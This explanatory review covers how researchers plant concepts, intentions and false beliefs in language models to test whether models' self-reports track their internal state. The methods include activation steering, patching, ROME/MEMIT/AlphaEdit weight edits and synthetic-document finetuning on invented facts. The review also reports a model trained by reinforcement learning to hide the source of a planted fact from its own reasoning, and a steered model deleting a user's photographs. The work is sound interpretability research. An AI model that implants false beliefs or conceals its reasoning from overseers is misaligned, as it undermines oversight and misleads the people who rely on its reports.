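# Planting beliefs with activation edits to test whether a language model's self-reports track its internal state

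## Why plant a state in a model before asking about it?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It learns which tokens tend to follow which from a large body of human writing. When a user asks a model about itself, it answers in the first person, with statements such as "I believe Paris is the capital of France," "I'm fairly sure," or "I picked option B because the second paragraph ruled out A." Researchers call these statements self-reports. To test whether self-reports depend on the internal states they describe, several groups since 2025 have written a known state into a model and then asked the model about it.

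Researchers plant a state first because a model's words alone don't show whether they reflect its internal state. A model may output "I believe the capital is Paris" because an internal state that stores this fact causes the sentence, or because it has learned to continue text as people would, and people write sentences of that kind. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that training data contain many demonstrations of introspection, so a model can imitate an introspective speaker whether or not it is one. Introspection here means a report that is accurate because it depends, by an internal route, on the state it describes. A fluent account without that dependence is called a confabulation.

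Several safety practices rely on the assumption that a model's account of itself tracks its computation. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, lists three: monitoring a model's written reasoning, asking it to criticise its own work, and asking how confident it is. Ordinary benchmarks cannot check this assumption because they grade the answer and don't record the computation behind it.

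### Invented reasons in people

Psychologists have met the same problem in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon", then gave them tasks such as naming a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the target word (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%, averaged across eight such cues. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but almost none offered them as a reason. They gave reasons such as their mother using Tide or liking the box. In a shop, the same researchers asked 52 passers-by to judge four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, almost everyone denied that it had influenced them.

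Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behavior using general theories about what plausibly causes what. If so, their explanations will be right whenever the real cause is a plausible one. A model's correct report is likewise weak evidence of introspection if an outsider would have guessed the same thing. Plunkett and colleagues addressed this by finetuning models to weigh the features of a classification problem by randomly generated numbers, which no one could guess from common sense. According to Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel's *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the models then reported the weights accurately, although the reports may have come from stored self-knowledge rather than from observing a decision as it happened.

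The 1977 evidence has weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson conceded. A word pair may have been one cause among several, so that "I like the box" was partly true, and the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, objects that the stocking case concerns knowledge of what caused a decision, while introspection concerns the decision itself. The objection also applies to models, because asking what state a model is in is different from asking why it acted, and a model could answer one question well and the other badly.

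In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to show that an individual's explanation of a choice was false. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. In the rest, they mostly defended a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde woman. Raters found these explanations as confident and detailed as explanations of real choices. A few participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, so the original choice had left some trace.

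An experimenter can set one particular representation inside a language model and then ask the model about it. As Ferrara observes, nobody can do this with a person. A psychologist can influence a volunteer's representations only through what the volunteer sees or holds.

### Layers, activations and probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each text position the residual stream. A layer does not replace this vector. It reads it, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

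h(next layer) = h(this layer) + what this layer computed

The computation can also use the vectors at earlier positions in the text, which is how information moves from one word to another. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one piece of text. The residual stream may hold a few hundred numbers per position in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

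Layers only add to the stream, so whatever enters it stays there unless a later layer cancels it. An experimenter can add a vector of her own in the same way, and the result feeds into every later layer. This is called an activation edit, and it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training.

Researchers test whether a state is present with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trace the simplest version, the linear probe, to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the products, and compares the total with a threshold. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Probes can also fail on material unlike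 their training data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones.

### The test in three steps

The experimenter plants a known state in the model, confirms with a second method that the edit produced that state, and then compares the model's report with the planted state. A recent experiment on pain shows what goes wrong when any of these steps is skipped.

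Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found a direction in the activations of several open-weight models that separates descriptions of pain from matched descriptions of fear, sadness and other related states. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added this direction to the residual stream while three models read a neutral task and wrote an answer. In a new turn, Ferrara then asked the models whether anything had changed and, if so, what. The models chose among pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push, and nothing.

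If Ferrara had asked the models how they felt without first editing their activations, nobody could have told whether the answers were right. The edit plants a known state, so researchers can compare the answers with it.

With the edit in place, the models almost always answered that nothing had changed. Qwen2.5-32B, in its unmodified form, gave this answer in all 17,640 of its reports, with or without an edit. From this answer alone, we can't tell whether the edit failed and the model was correct, or the edit worked and the model missed it. Telling these apart requires another way to check the state, and Ferrara had two. A linear probe at the position where the report begins distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% balanced accuracy. The model's behavior also changed. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs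 in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain direction, compared with 16% to 29% under the sadness direction. The edit had therefore produced a state that affected behavior, but the model's reports didn't reflect it.

The second step also limits how literally we can take the word "pain". When Ferrara had an edited model complete sentences ending in "I feel:", the pain direction produced words like "guilty" and "ashamed", but never a word for physical pain. The experimenter chose the label, so a model in a state closer to self-reproach could still be reporting accurately if it didn't tick "pain". Ticking "nothing" would be stronger evidence of an inaccurate report.

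The comparison in the third step needs care too, because a report can match the planted state for the wrong reason. At the highest dose and under one wording of the question, Llama-3.1-8B did name pain in 4 of 120 trials. Ferrara had also shown the same model, with no edit, nothing but the altered transcript, and there it named pain in 3 of the same 120. The hits came almost entirely from clues in the text. Another guard is the sham run, in which the experimenter changes nothing and asks the same question. A model that announces a change every time will be right on every edited trial and wrong on every sham. Researchers therefore score the gap between the two, often as

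d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of edited runs on which the model reports a change, F is the share of sham runs on which it does so, and z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. When the two shares are equal, d′ is zero, however often the model said yes.

### Concepts, intentions, beliefs and confidence

The simplest thing to plant is a concept, which on its own is neither true nor false. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, subtracted the average over many other words, and used the remainder as a vector for that word's concept. Adding the vector to the activations pushes the model toward the topic.

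An intention is a state that represents what the model is about to do. Lindsey forced a model to answer a question with an out-of-place word, "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. By default, the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey planted an intention by adding the "bread" vector to the activations before the forced word, the model accepted the word as its own. Adding the same vector after the word, during the follow-up question, had no similar effect, so this ordinary concept vector worked like a plan because of its place in the sequence.

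A belief is something the model takes to be true. It may be factual (the capital of France is Rome) or situational, meaning it concerns the model's current circumstances (this conversation is a test). A concept vector for Rome makes the model mention Rome more often. But a model that believed Rome was the French capital would also have to change its answer about which river runs through that capital, and stick to the new answer when a user objected. Researchers call the extent of such changes belief depth.

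Confidence is also distinct from belief, since it can vary while the belief stays the same. Two models can both answer "Paris", one nearly certain and the other close to guessing, and an experimenter may try to change the certainty without changing the answer.

Most experiments so far plant concepts, because the same method produces a vector for almost any word. Their results are only indirect evidence about beliefs. A model that correctly names an injected "bread" concept has reported that a topic is active in it, but has not reported what it takes to be true.

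### Four criteria for introspective awareness

A report that matches a planted state may still not be introspection. Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection, and later experimenters have adopted or disputed them.

The first is accuracy: the description must be correct. Models break this condition when they claim knowledge they lack, or deny knowledge they have.

A model's self-report is grounded only if it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. When a model says it is a transformer-based language model, the report is accurate but ungrounded, because the model learned the sentence in training and did not inspect its own architecture to produce it. Researchers can test for grounding directly by running the same prompt with and without the edit.

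Internality rules out reports that rely on the model reading its own output. If an experimenter steers a model to dwell on one subject, the model may notice after a few sentences, but so would anyone else reading them. Comsa and Shanahan reported that, after writing a sentence, a model could name its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts that a model prompted to write a "factual" sentence generally reports a low temperature, which suggests that it judges by the kind of sentence. Internality is closely related to privileged access, the idea that a model might have information about itself that an outsider could not get as easily.

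The last condition, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. Suppose an edit pushes a model to output "love", and someone asks what it is thinking about. It begins "I am thinking about", and the edit makes it add "love". The report is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model need not have represented that it was thinking about love before it produced that word. Lindsey requires the model to represent the fact about its own state before or while reporting it. He approaches this by asking the model whether it detects an unexpected thought, since naming the planted concept alone does not answer that question. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, passed this test in about 20% of trials. Lindsey treats the evidence for metacognitive representation as indirect.

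Singh and colleagues doubt that such questions are enough to establish introspection. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain size would reliably detect many edits by an internal route, but it would not monitor anything in the sense people usually mean by introspection. Since counting correct answers cannot distinguish this rule from introspection, Singh and colleagues ask for evidence about how the model is organised internally.

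Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, take a broader view of introspection, in which noticing an anomaly can be the first stage, provided the edit does not translate directly into the answer. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". They counted only the first token of the reply, so the model had no earlier answer of its own to read. They found some evidence that the edit does not translate directly into the answer. When they held a small group of the model's components at their unedited values, the model often stopped naming positions, and supplying the information about location did not fully restore those answers.

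## How is a state written into a model?

An experimenter can plant a state by changing the activations a model computes while it reads a text, or by changing the weights that produce those activations. An activation edit lasts only while the experimenter applies it, so the same model can answer the same question with and without it. A weight edit can affect every later conversation, as a fact learned in ordinary training would.

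### Adding a steering vector

A steering vector comes from two sets of texts that differ in one respect. To steer a model toward flattery, an experimenter might pair each question with a flattering answer in one set and a frank answer in the other. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, describe the standard recipe, difference-in-means. The experimenter runs both sets through the model, records the activation at one layer for each text, and averages the differences:

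v = average of (a⁺ − a⁻)

Here a⁺ is the activation on a text with the trait and a⁻ is the activation on its partner without it. Whatever the partners share, such as the topic of the question, largely cancels out. While the model processes a new text, the experimenter adds the vector to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv

Here, h is the activation the model would have had without the edit, and α sets how strongly the edit pushes the model toward the trait. A negative α pushes the model away from it.

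Suppose the residual stream held only three numbers per position. Two texts about bread give the activations (2, 1, 5) and (4, 1, 3), which average (3, 1, 4). Two matched texts about other things give (1, 1, 4) and (1, 3, 4), which average (1, 2, 4). Subtracting the second average from the first gives v = (2, −1, 0). The model now reads an unrelated sentence, with activation h = (0.5, 2, 3). At two different strengths, the edit gives:

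α = 1: h′ = (2.5, 1, 3)

α = 2: h′ = (4.5, 0, 3)

The third number stays at 3 because the bread texts and the other texts had the same average in that position. A linear probe that used v as its weights would score the original sentence at −1, the weaker edit at 4 and the stronger edit at 9. The real bread texts score 3 and 7, so the weaker edit's score is within their range and the stronger edit's score is above it.

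The edit leaves the words of the prompt and the earlier layers' work on them as they were.

This method dates from 2023. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced Activation Addition, which needs as few as two prompts and adds the difference between their activations at some positions in the text. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged this difference over hundreds of pairs of prompts to reduce noise, and added the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt. Lindsey made his concept vectors in a similar way. He also used single pairs. For an "all caps" vector, he subtracted the activations on a control prompt from those on a prompt in capital letters.

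In all these versions, the vector contains whatever separated the two sets of texts. If the bread texts were also more cheerful than the others, v would contain some cheerfulness too, and the experimenter's label for v would be incomplete.

### Choosing the layer, positions and strength

The edit must be made early enough to leave sufficient later layers to process it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore edited layer 40, which left half the network after the edit. Lindsey got the most correct reports of injected concepts from Claude Opus 4.1 when the injection was about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers.

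Experimenters usually find the best layer by trial. Hundia and colleagues tried 22 layers at five strengths, or 110 steered runs for each trait in each model. They also tested a shortcut that scores each layer by how far apart the two sets of activations lie along v, relative to their spread. Trying only the three highest-scoring layers took 15 runs and kept a median of 97% of the best improvement on multiple-choice questions. On free-form answers it kept 90% to 100%, depending on where in the text they recorded the activations.

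These searches look for the layer where the vector changes behavior most, which may not be the layer where a model can report the change. The best layer can also depend on the kind of report. In Lindsey's experiments, planting an intention to say a word worked best at an earlier layer than injecting a concept for the model to name.

The experimenter also chooses where to record activations and where to add the vector. Hundia and colleagues compared recording at the last token before the reply, at the last token of the reply, and averaged over the whole reply. Lindsey recorded just before the reply began. When he asked models about injected thoughts, he added the vector from the line break before the question until the end of the reply, so it was active while the model wrote its report and could affect the wording directly. Zou and colleagues reduced this risk by adding the vector at a single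 labelled position in the prompt.

Strength is hard to compare between experiments because raw vectors differ in length. The toy vector (2, −1, 0) has length √5, or about 2.24, so α = 2 moves the activation by about 4.5. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) first scales each vector to length 1, so α alone determines the size of the edit. Lindsey most often got correct reports at strengths 2 and 4. The model tended not to report weaker injections, and much stronger ones produced garbled text. A run at α = 0 can serve as the sham run because it uses the same software but leaves the activation unchanged.

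### Copying a state from another prompt

Activation patching replaces an activation with one the model produced on a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with two landmarks. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the activation at a chosen layer and position with the saved one. The words of the second prompt and everything the model computed before the patched point stay the same. If the model's prediction shifts from "Rome" toward "Paris", the copied activation carried information about the landmark.

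The prompts determine what the patch can plant. The Louvre and Colosseum prompts are both English sentences about a landmark's location, so patching between them changes the landmark and little else. Patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would change the language instead.

A copied state may be more natural than an added vector because the model produced it on a real text, whereas the sum h + αv may match nothing the model produces by itself, as the stronger edit in the toy example showed. But the copied activation sits alongside activations that still come from the original prompt, and the combination may be unnatural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that copying only some of an activation's numbers can also create a combination the model would not normally produce.

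Copying an activation from another prompt can also have too little effect to plant a state. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave a Llama model worked examples of English-to-Spanish translation and a Qwen model examples of turning present-tense verbs into past tense. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, which broke the pattern, and tried to restore the task by editing activations. Copying the final-token activation from the intact prompt at one layer had less than 2% of the effect of copying it at that layer and all later ones. Adding a steering vector once at the same layer had 54% of the multi-layer effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations. The vectors had almost no effect when shrunk to that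 length. The experiment covers one task and one layer in each model, chosen because steering worked well there, so it doesn't show how common this is.

The same researchers planted a state more precisely in a task with known rules. They finetuned models to track a position through a series of moves, writing down the current state after each one. Part of that state was a hidden bit, a 0 or 1 that depended on the order of the moves. To flip the bit inside the model, they took the difference between the model's average activations in the two states and kept only the part in 16 directions that distinguished the bit's values. They added this at the token where the model had written the bit, without changing the token itself. In test cases where the edited and original states led to different next bits, the model gave the next bit that matched the edited state 80% of the time in one version of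 the task and 91% in the other. Edits confined to 16 random directions achieved about 2%. When the researchers changed the upcoming move, the answer changed accordingly, so the edit had given the model a state to compute with rather than a fixed answer.

### Rewriting a stored fact in the weights

A weight edit changes a stored fact once, whereas an activation edit has to be repeated on every run. The main weight-editing methods treat part of the network as a lookup table. Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward block, which processes the vector at each position separately. When the input contains a subject's name, the block computes a vector k, the key, which identifies the subject. Multiplying k by the block's last weight matrix, W, gives the value, a vector that carries the information retrieved about that subject.

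Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used this picture to build Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model, recalls facts. They added noise to the subject's name in 1,000 factual prompts, then restored one activation at a time to its clean value. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points, and most of that effect came through the feed-forward blocks.

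To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It computes the key k by averaging the input to W at the last token of "Space Needle", with various random snippets of text placed before the name.
2. It searches for a target value m that makes the model complete the factual prompt with "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the tower remains a tower.
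3. It changes W so that the key k now retrieves m:

W′ = W + (m − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The term m − Wk is the gap between the desired value and the current one. C records how keys vary across ordinary text, and the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks the directions that ordinary keys use heavily, so the edit interferes less with other facts. Multiplying W′ by k cancels the fraction and leaves exactly m. For another subject with key q, the value shifts by

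(m − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

If that last fraction is one-tenth, the other subject receives one-tenth of the Space Needle's change. If it is zero, the other subject's value stays the same.

The formula implies that the edit acts when the input resembles the Space Needle's key. A question about which tower dominates Seattle's skyline doesn't name the Space Needle, so the edit may not change the answer. The choice of layer is also uncertain, because *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported a mismatch between where tracing locates facts and where edits work.

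ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method named MEMIT. They stacked the new keys as the columns of a matrix K and the new target values as the columns of M, and computed a single change to W:

Δ = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹, where R = M − WK

ROME forces the new key to retrieve its target exactly. MEMIT instead minimises the total squared error over old and new facts, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, so it can accept a small error on one fact to reduce errors on others. A larger C gives more weight to old facts. MEMIT also spreads the change across several layers (layers 3 to 8 in the model GPT-J). After researchers used MEMIT to insert 10,000 facts, GPT-J gave the new answer for 96.7% of them, compared with 21.0% when they applied ROME repeatedly.

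Long series of such edits can still damage a model's other knowledge. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, therefore restrict the change to directions that the keys of other facts hardly use. They collect keys for 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and construct a projection P, a matrix that removes every direction in which those keys vary noticeably. Since PK₀ is then approximately zero,

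(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀

and the old keys retrieve the same values as before. For a first batch of edits, the change is

ΔP = R Kᵀ P (K Kᵀ P + I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. This resembles MEMIT's formula, but P now does the protecting that C did before.

Suppose each key had three numbers and the third was zero in every old key. P would keep only the third number, so a new subject's key of (1, 2, 0.5) would become (0, 0, 0.5). The edit would then depend only on the third number and would not change the model's output for any old key. If the new key's third number were also zero, P would turn the whole key into zeros and the edit could not store the new fact. This method protects facts whose keys lie in the directions sampled from Wikipedia, but other facts may still change.

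Steering vectors can also be turned into weight edits. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the attention heads and neurons whose output already points along a steering vector and weakens those whose output points against it, using rank-one changes like ROME's. The effect lasts without further intervention and varies with the input, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector every time.

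### Finetuning on documents from an invented world

ROME and its successors need a fact made up of a subject, a relation and an object. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) can plant a more complicated claim, such as a false account of how professionals bake cakes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start by writing a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. For the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, it would supply background, reasons and consequences that answer questions the claim alone leaves open, such as why the cakes don't burn.

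A language model then proposes types of document, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and specific ideas for each type. It writes, criticises and revises the documents, all of which present the claim as true. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and finetune the target model to predict the next token in both. They also put a short tag before each synthetic document and exclude the tag from the training objective. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tends to bring up the planted claim when answering unrelated questions.

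Slocum and colleagues train with LoRA, which learns a small set of additional weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Unlike AlphaEdit, LoRA doesn't protect any particular fact, because the additional weights can affect every answer. The experimenter knows what the training documents contain, but not everything the model learned from them.

To compare SDF with AlphaEdit, the researchers split each universe context into single-sentence claims and turned each claim into an edit that replaced one phrase with another, such as "350F" with "450F". AlphaEdit then planted many separate associations, while SDF trained the model on text that connected them. Whether a method changes the model's answer is a separate question from how deeply it instils the belief.

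### One model for any fact in a tag

SDF needs a new training run for every fact or set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) instead trained a single model to adopt whatever fact the experimenter places in a special tag in its prompt. They call this prompt-conditioned SDF.

The researchers used Claude models to write about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas, from astronomy to video games, and up to 500 documents for each fact. The documents varied in type, tone and length, and in whether they stated the fact outright or mentioned it in passing. Each training example opened with the fact inside a tag, followed by a document that treated it as true. The researchers trained the model to predict only the document. Over many examples with different facts, the model could learn to continue as though any fact in the tag were true.

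Training on these examples alone also made the model mention the tag, so the researchers added documents about true facts to keep the tag from signalling falsehood. They also added ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, paired with the original model's answers. The main training set had about 527,000 examples, 94% of them documents, and covered 1,025 facts. The researchers tried three learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights. They chose the lowest because at the two higher rates the model adopted training facts even when the tag was absent.

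At test time, the experimenter writes a new fact in the tag and uses the model normally. Training on more facts made the model more likely to act on new ones without citing the tag. On simple questions, it did this 9% of the time before training and 86% after training on 10,000 facts. The experimenter can also remove the fact and ask again as a control, just as they could switch off an activation edit.

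Some versions of the model then went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for acting as if the fact were true without ever naming the tag or the prompt as its source, even in their written reasoning. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this could teach the model to stop mentioning the tag without making it believe the fact more. This training also makes these versions poor subjects for questions about where a belief came from, because it rewarded them for leaving out the correct answer.

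### The techniques compared

The last column of the table matters for internality, since a model could simply read a planted fact that stands in its prompt.

| Technique | What the experimenter edits | How long the edit lasts | How precisely the experimenter knows the content | Could the model notice it from text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Activations, by addition | While the experimenter applies it | Roughly: whatever separated the two sets of texts | Not from the prompt, but possibly from its own reply |
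| Patching | Activations, by replacement | While the experimenter applies it | Fairly well: some part of the difference between two prompts | Not from the prompt, but possibly from its own reply |
| ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit | Selected weight matrices | Until someone reverses it | Exactly for the target fact, less so for side effects | Not from the prompt, but possibly from its own reply |
| SDF | Additional weights that can affect every answer | As long as those weights stay in use | Exactly for the documents, less so for what the model learned from them | Not from the prompt, but possibly from its own reply |
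| Prompt-conditioned SDF | Weights once, then the fact in the tag | The training lasts; each fact lasts while it is in the prompt | Exactly for the wording in the tag | Yes, the fact is in the prompt |

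## When does a planted fact count as a belief?

Several of these techniques could get a model to answer that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, but the answer alone doesn't show that the model believes it. The edit may only have made "450" a likely word after questions about cakes and ovens. If the claim is in the prompt, the model may be treating it as an instruction. Or the model may be playing the part of someone who believes it, as it would if a user asked for a story about an eccentric baker.

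Other questions can separate these cases. If the edit changed only the likely answer to one kind of question, the model will probably still use 350°F when a user asks it to write software for a smart oven. A model that is following an instruction often cites the instruction, with a phrase like "according to the facts provided". A model that is playing a part can drop the part when a wrong answer would hurt someone. A model that believed the claim would write 450°F into the software, present it as common knowledge, and stick to it even when a wrong answer would hurt someone.

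A self-report test requires an edit that changes what the model believes, not just what it says. Suppose an edit only makes "450°F" the likely answer to questions about cakes. When the experimenter asks what temperature the model believes is right, it answers that it believes 450°F is right. This report agrees with the edit only because the edit produced its words, and a model with no access to its own states could give the same answer. The agreement is therefore not evidence that the model's self-reports track its internal state. Before testing self-reports, the experimenter needs separate evidence that the model holds the belief.

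### Can a language model believe anything?

Some researchers doubt that the word "belief" applies to language models at all. Shanahan argued in 2022 that a language model by itself has no real knowledge, since it only predicts what comes next in a sequence. On this view, planting a "belief" only changes which words the model predicts.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this argument rests on a confusion between the goal of training and the means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans came to track the truth about many things in the process. A model might likewise predict text partly by keeping track of which statements are true. This reply shows only that models could have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out to have no internal state that functions as a belief, in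 which case they think it would not be very useful to talk about models' beliefs. They also set aside other sceptical arguments, such as those about whether a model's words refer to anything in the world.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, raise a different doubt, that a model may have no single set of beliefs to edit. It might simulate many speakers and express different speakers' beliefs in different contexts, in which case it is unclear whose beliefs an edit changes. Or it might be more like a database, which stores whatever people put into it without checking that the entries are consistent. Even if a model has some process for revising its beliefs in light of evidence, Hase and colleagues see no clear reason why finetuning on a few question-and-answer pairs would trigger it.

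Experimenters can test self-reports without settling whether a model has beliefs in the full human sense. But the planted state must affect the model's answers, reasoning and actions as a belief would, or the self-report has nothing to be right or wrong about.

### Four standards for a belief inside a model

Economists can use money to encourage people to report their beliefs honestly. They ask for a probability and pay the forecaster according to how close it comes to what happens, so a person who wants the money does best by stating her real opinion. A model can't receive the money, but researchers can inspect and change its internals, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for belief in the activations. They set four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

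**Accuracy.** A representation of truth should be right about things the model ought to know, or it can't help explain why the model performs well. But a probe can be accurate by detecting something that merely coincides with truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that accurately sorted true statements from false ones in data without negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

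**Coherence.** Beliefs should fit together. If the representation carries degrees of belief, these should roughly obey the rules of probability:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Readings for a statement and its negation should sum to 1, so 0.9 for "Paris is in France" and 0.6 for "Paris is not in France" would be incoherent. Paraphrases should also get the same reading, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" should score like "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test coherence even on questions whose answers they don't know, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. But coherence alone can't identify belief, because other properties, such as "most Westerners believe this", are about as coherent as truth.

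**Uniformity** means that the same method should decode the model's beliefs about cities, numbers and job applicants. This standard is partly practical, because if each subject needed its own probe, researchers could never read a belief they didn't already know about. The evidence for uniformity is mixed. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative phrasings.

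Under the **use** criterion, the model should rely on the representation to work out its output. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true. An experimenter pushes that representation toward false and asks what to take out in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper over an umbrella, it was using the representation. Such tests are generally hard to design because what a model does with a belief also depends on its aims. Accurate beliefs help both a truthful model and a deceptive one, but the two produce different outputs.

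A planted falsehood is inaccurate by design, so researchers can't apply the first standard to it directly. Instead, they can use ordinary facts to learn how the model represents truth, then check whether it represents the planted claim as true.

### What should an edited model believe?

To test for either coherence or use, the experimenter must know what follows from the planted claim. Hase and colleagues argue that this is often unclear. They compare model editing with belief revision, the philosophical study of how a rational agent should take in new information. Philosophers have not agreed on a single theory of which old beliefs the agent should give up.

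Suppose an edit plants the claim that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Are they both American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else? A Bayesian agent, which updates its degrees of belief by the rules of probability, would decide by how likely it thought each option before. Imagine that before the edit the model gave three chances in a million to Trudeau being American and one in a million to Obama being Canadian. If we treat the two as independent and ignore other countries, then after the edit

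P(both American) ≈ 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75

If the two starting numbers were swapped, the answer would be 0.25. The right response therefore depends on tiny background probabilities that nobody has measured and that may differ between models. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier model-editing work that took a model's background beliefs into account when judging its behavior after an edit.

More drastic claims have consequences that nobody can work out. If the moon were made of cheese, for example, we couldn't say whether the Apollo missions brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Edits also lack context. A typical editing dataset pairs "The Space Needle is in" with "London" and gives no source or evidence, so it's unclear whether the tower was moved to London or built there.

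Hase and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on sentences generated from facts in Wikidata, a public database, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to provide exact correct probabilities. They then edited the transformer and compared its probabilities with the Bayesian model's. The edits generalised poorly, and the transformer's probabilities for related facts consistently diverged from the correct ones.

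For a model trained on the web, there is no answer key for what else should change when a fact is planted. If an edited model gives the old answer to an indirect question, the edit may be shallow, or the question may have no settled answer. The universe contexts used in synthetic document finetuning (SDF) can specify some of these answers in advance, such as whether the length of Earth's year would change if gravity followed a different law.

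### Measuring belief depth

Slocum and colleagues drew on both of these papers to design tests of belief depth. They measured three things: whether a model applies a planted claim in related contexts (generality), whether the claim survives scrutiny and argument (robustness), and whether the model represents it as it represents true statements. They planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. The claims fell into four classes of plausibility:

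| Class | Number | What the claim contradicts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Basic knowledge of science or history | Honeybees defending a colony can exceed 80 mph |
| Subtle | 5 | Technical knowledge | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before cutoff | 5 | Reports of a recent event in the training data | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
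| After cutoff | 5 | Nothing the model has read | The Assad regime crushed an uprising in December 2024 |

The researchers compared SDF and AlphaEdit with plain prompting. For each claim, Claude wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation), each meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one.

To test generality, the researchers gave each model tasks in which the claim mattered but the prompt didn't state it. Some tasks were practical, such as writing code for an oven. Others asked about a consequence of the claim, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries, or for a rough estimate, such as what bakeries spend on maintaining ovens that run hotter. Another model judged whether each response fitted a world where the claim was true or the real world.

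Prompted and SDF models both applied the planted claims widely, though they applied egregious claims less. AlphaEdit models mostly didn't apply the claims. One planted claim was that traders unconsciously set prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether finance students should study psychology, the SDF and prompted models recommended it and cited the invented researcher who had supposedly discovered the effect. The AlphaEdit model weighed both sides and never mentioned the effect.

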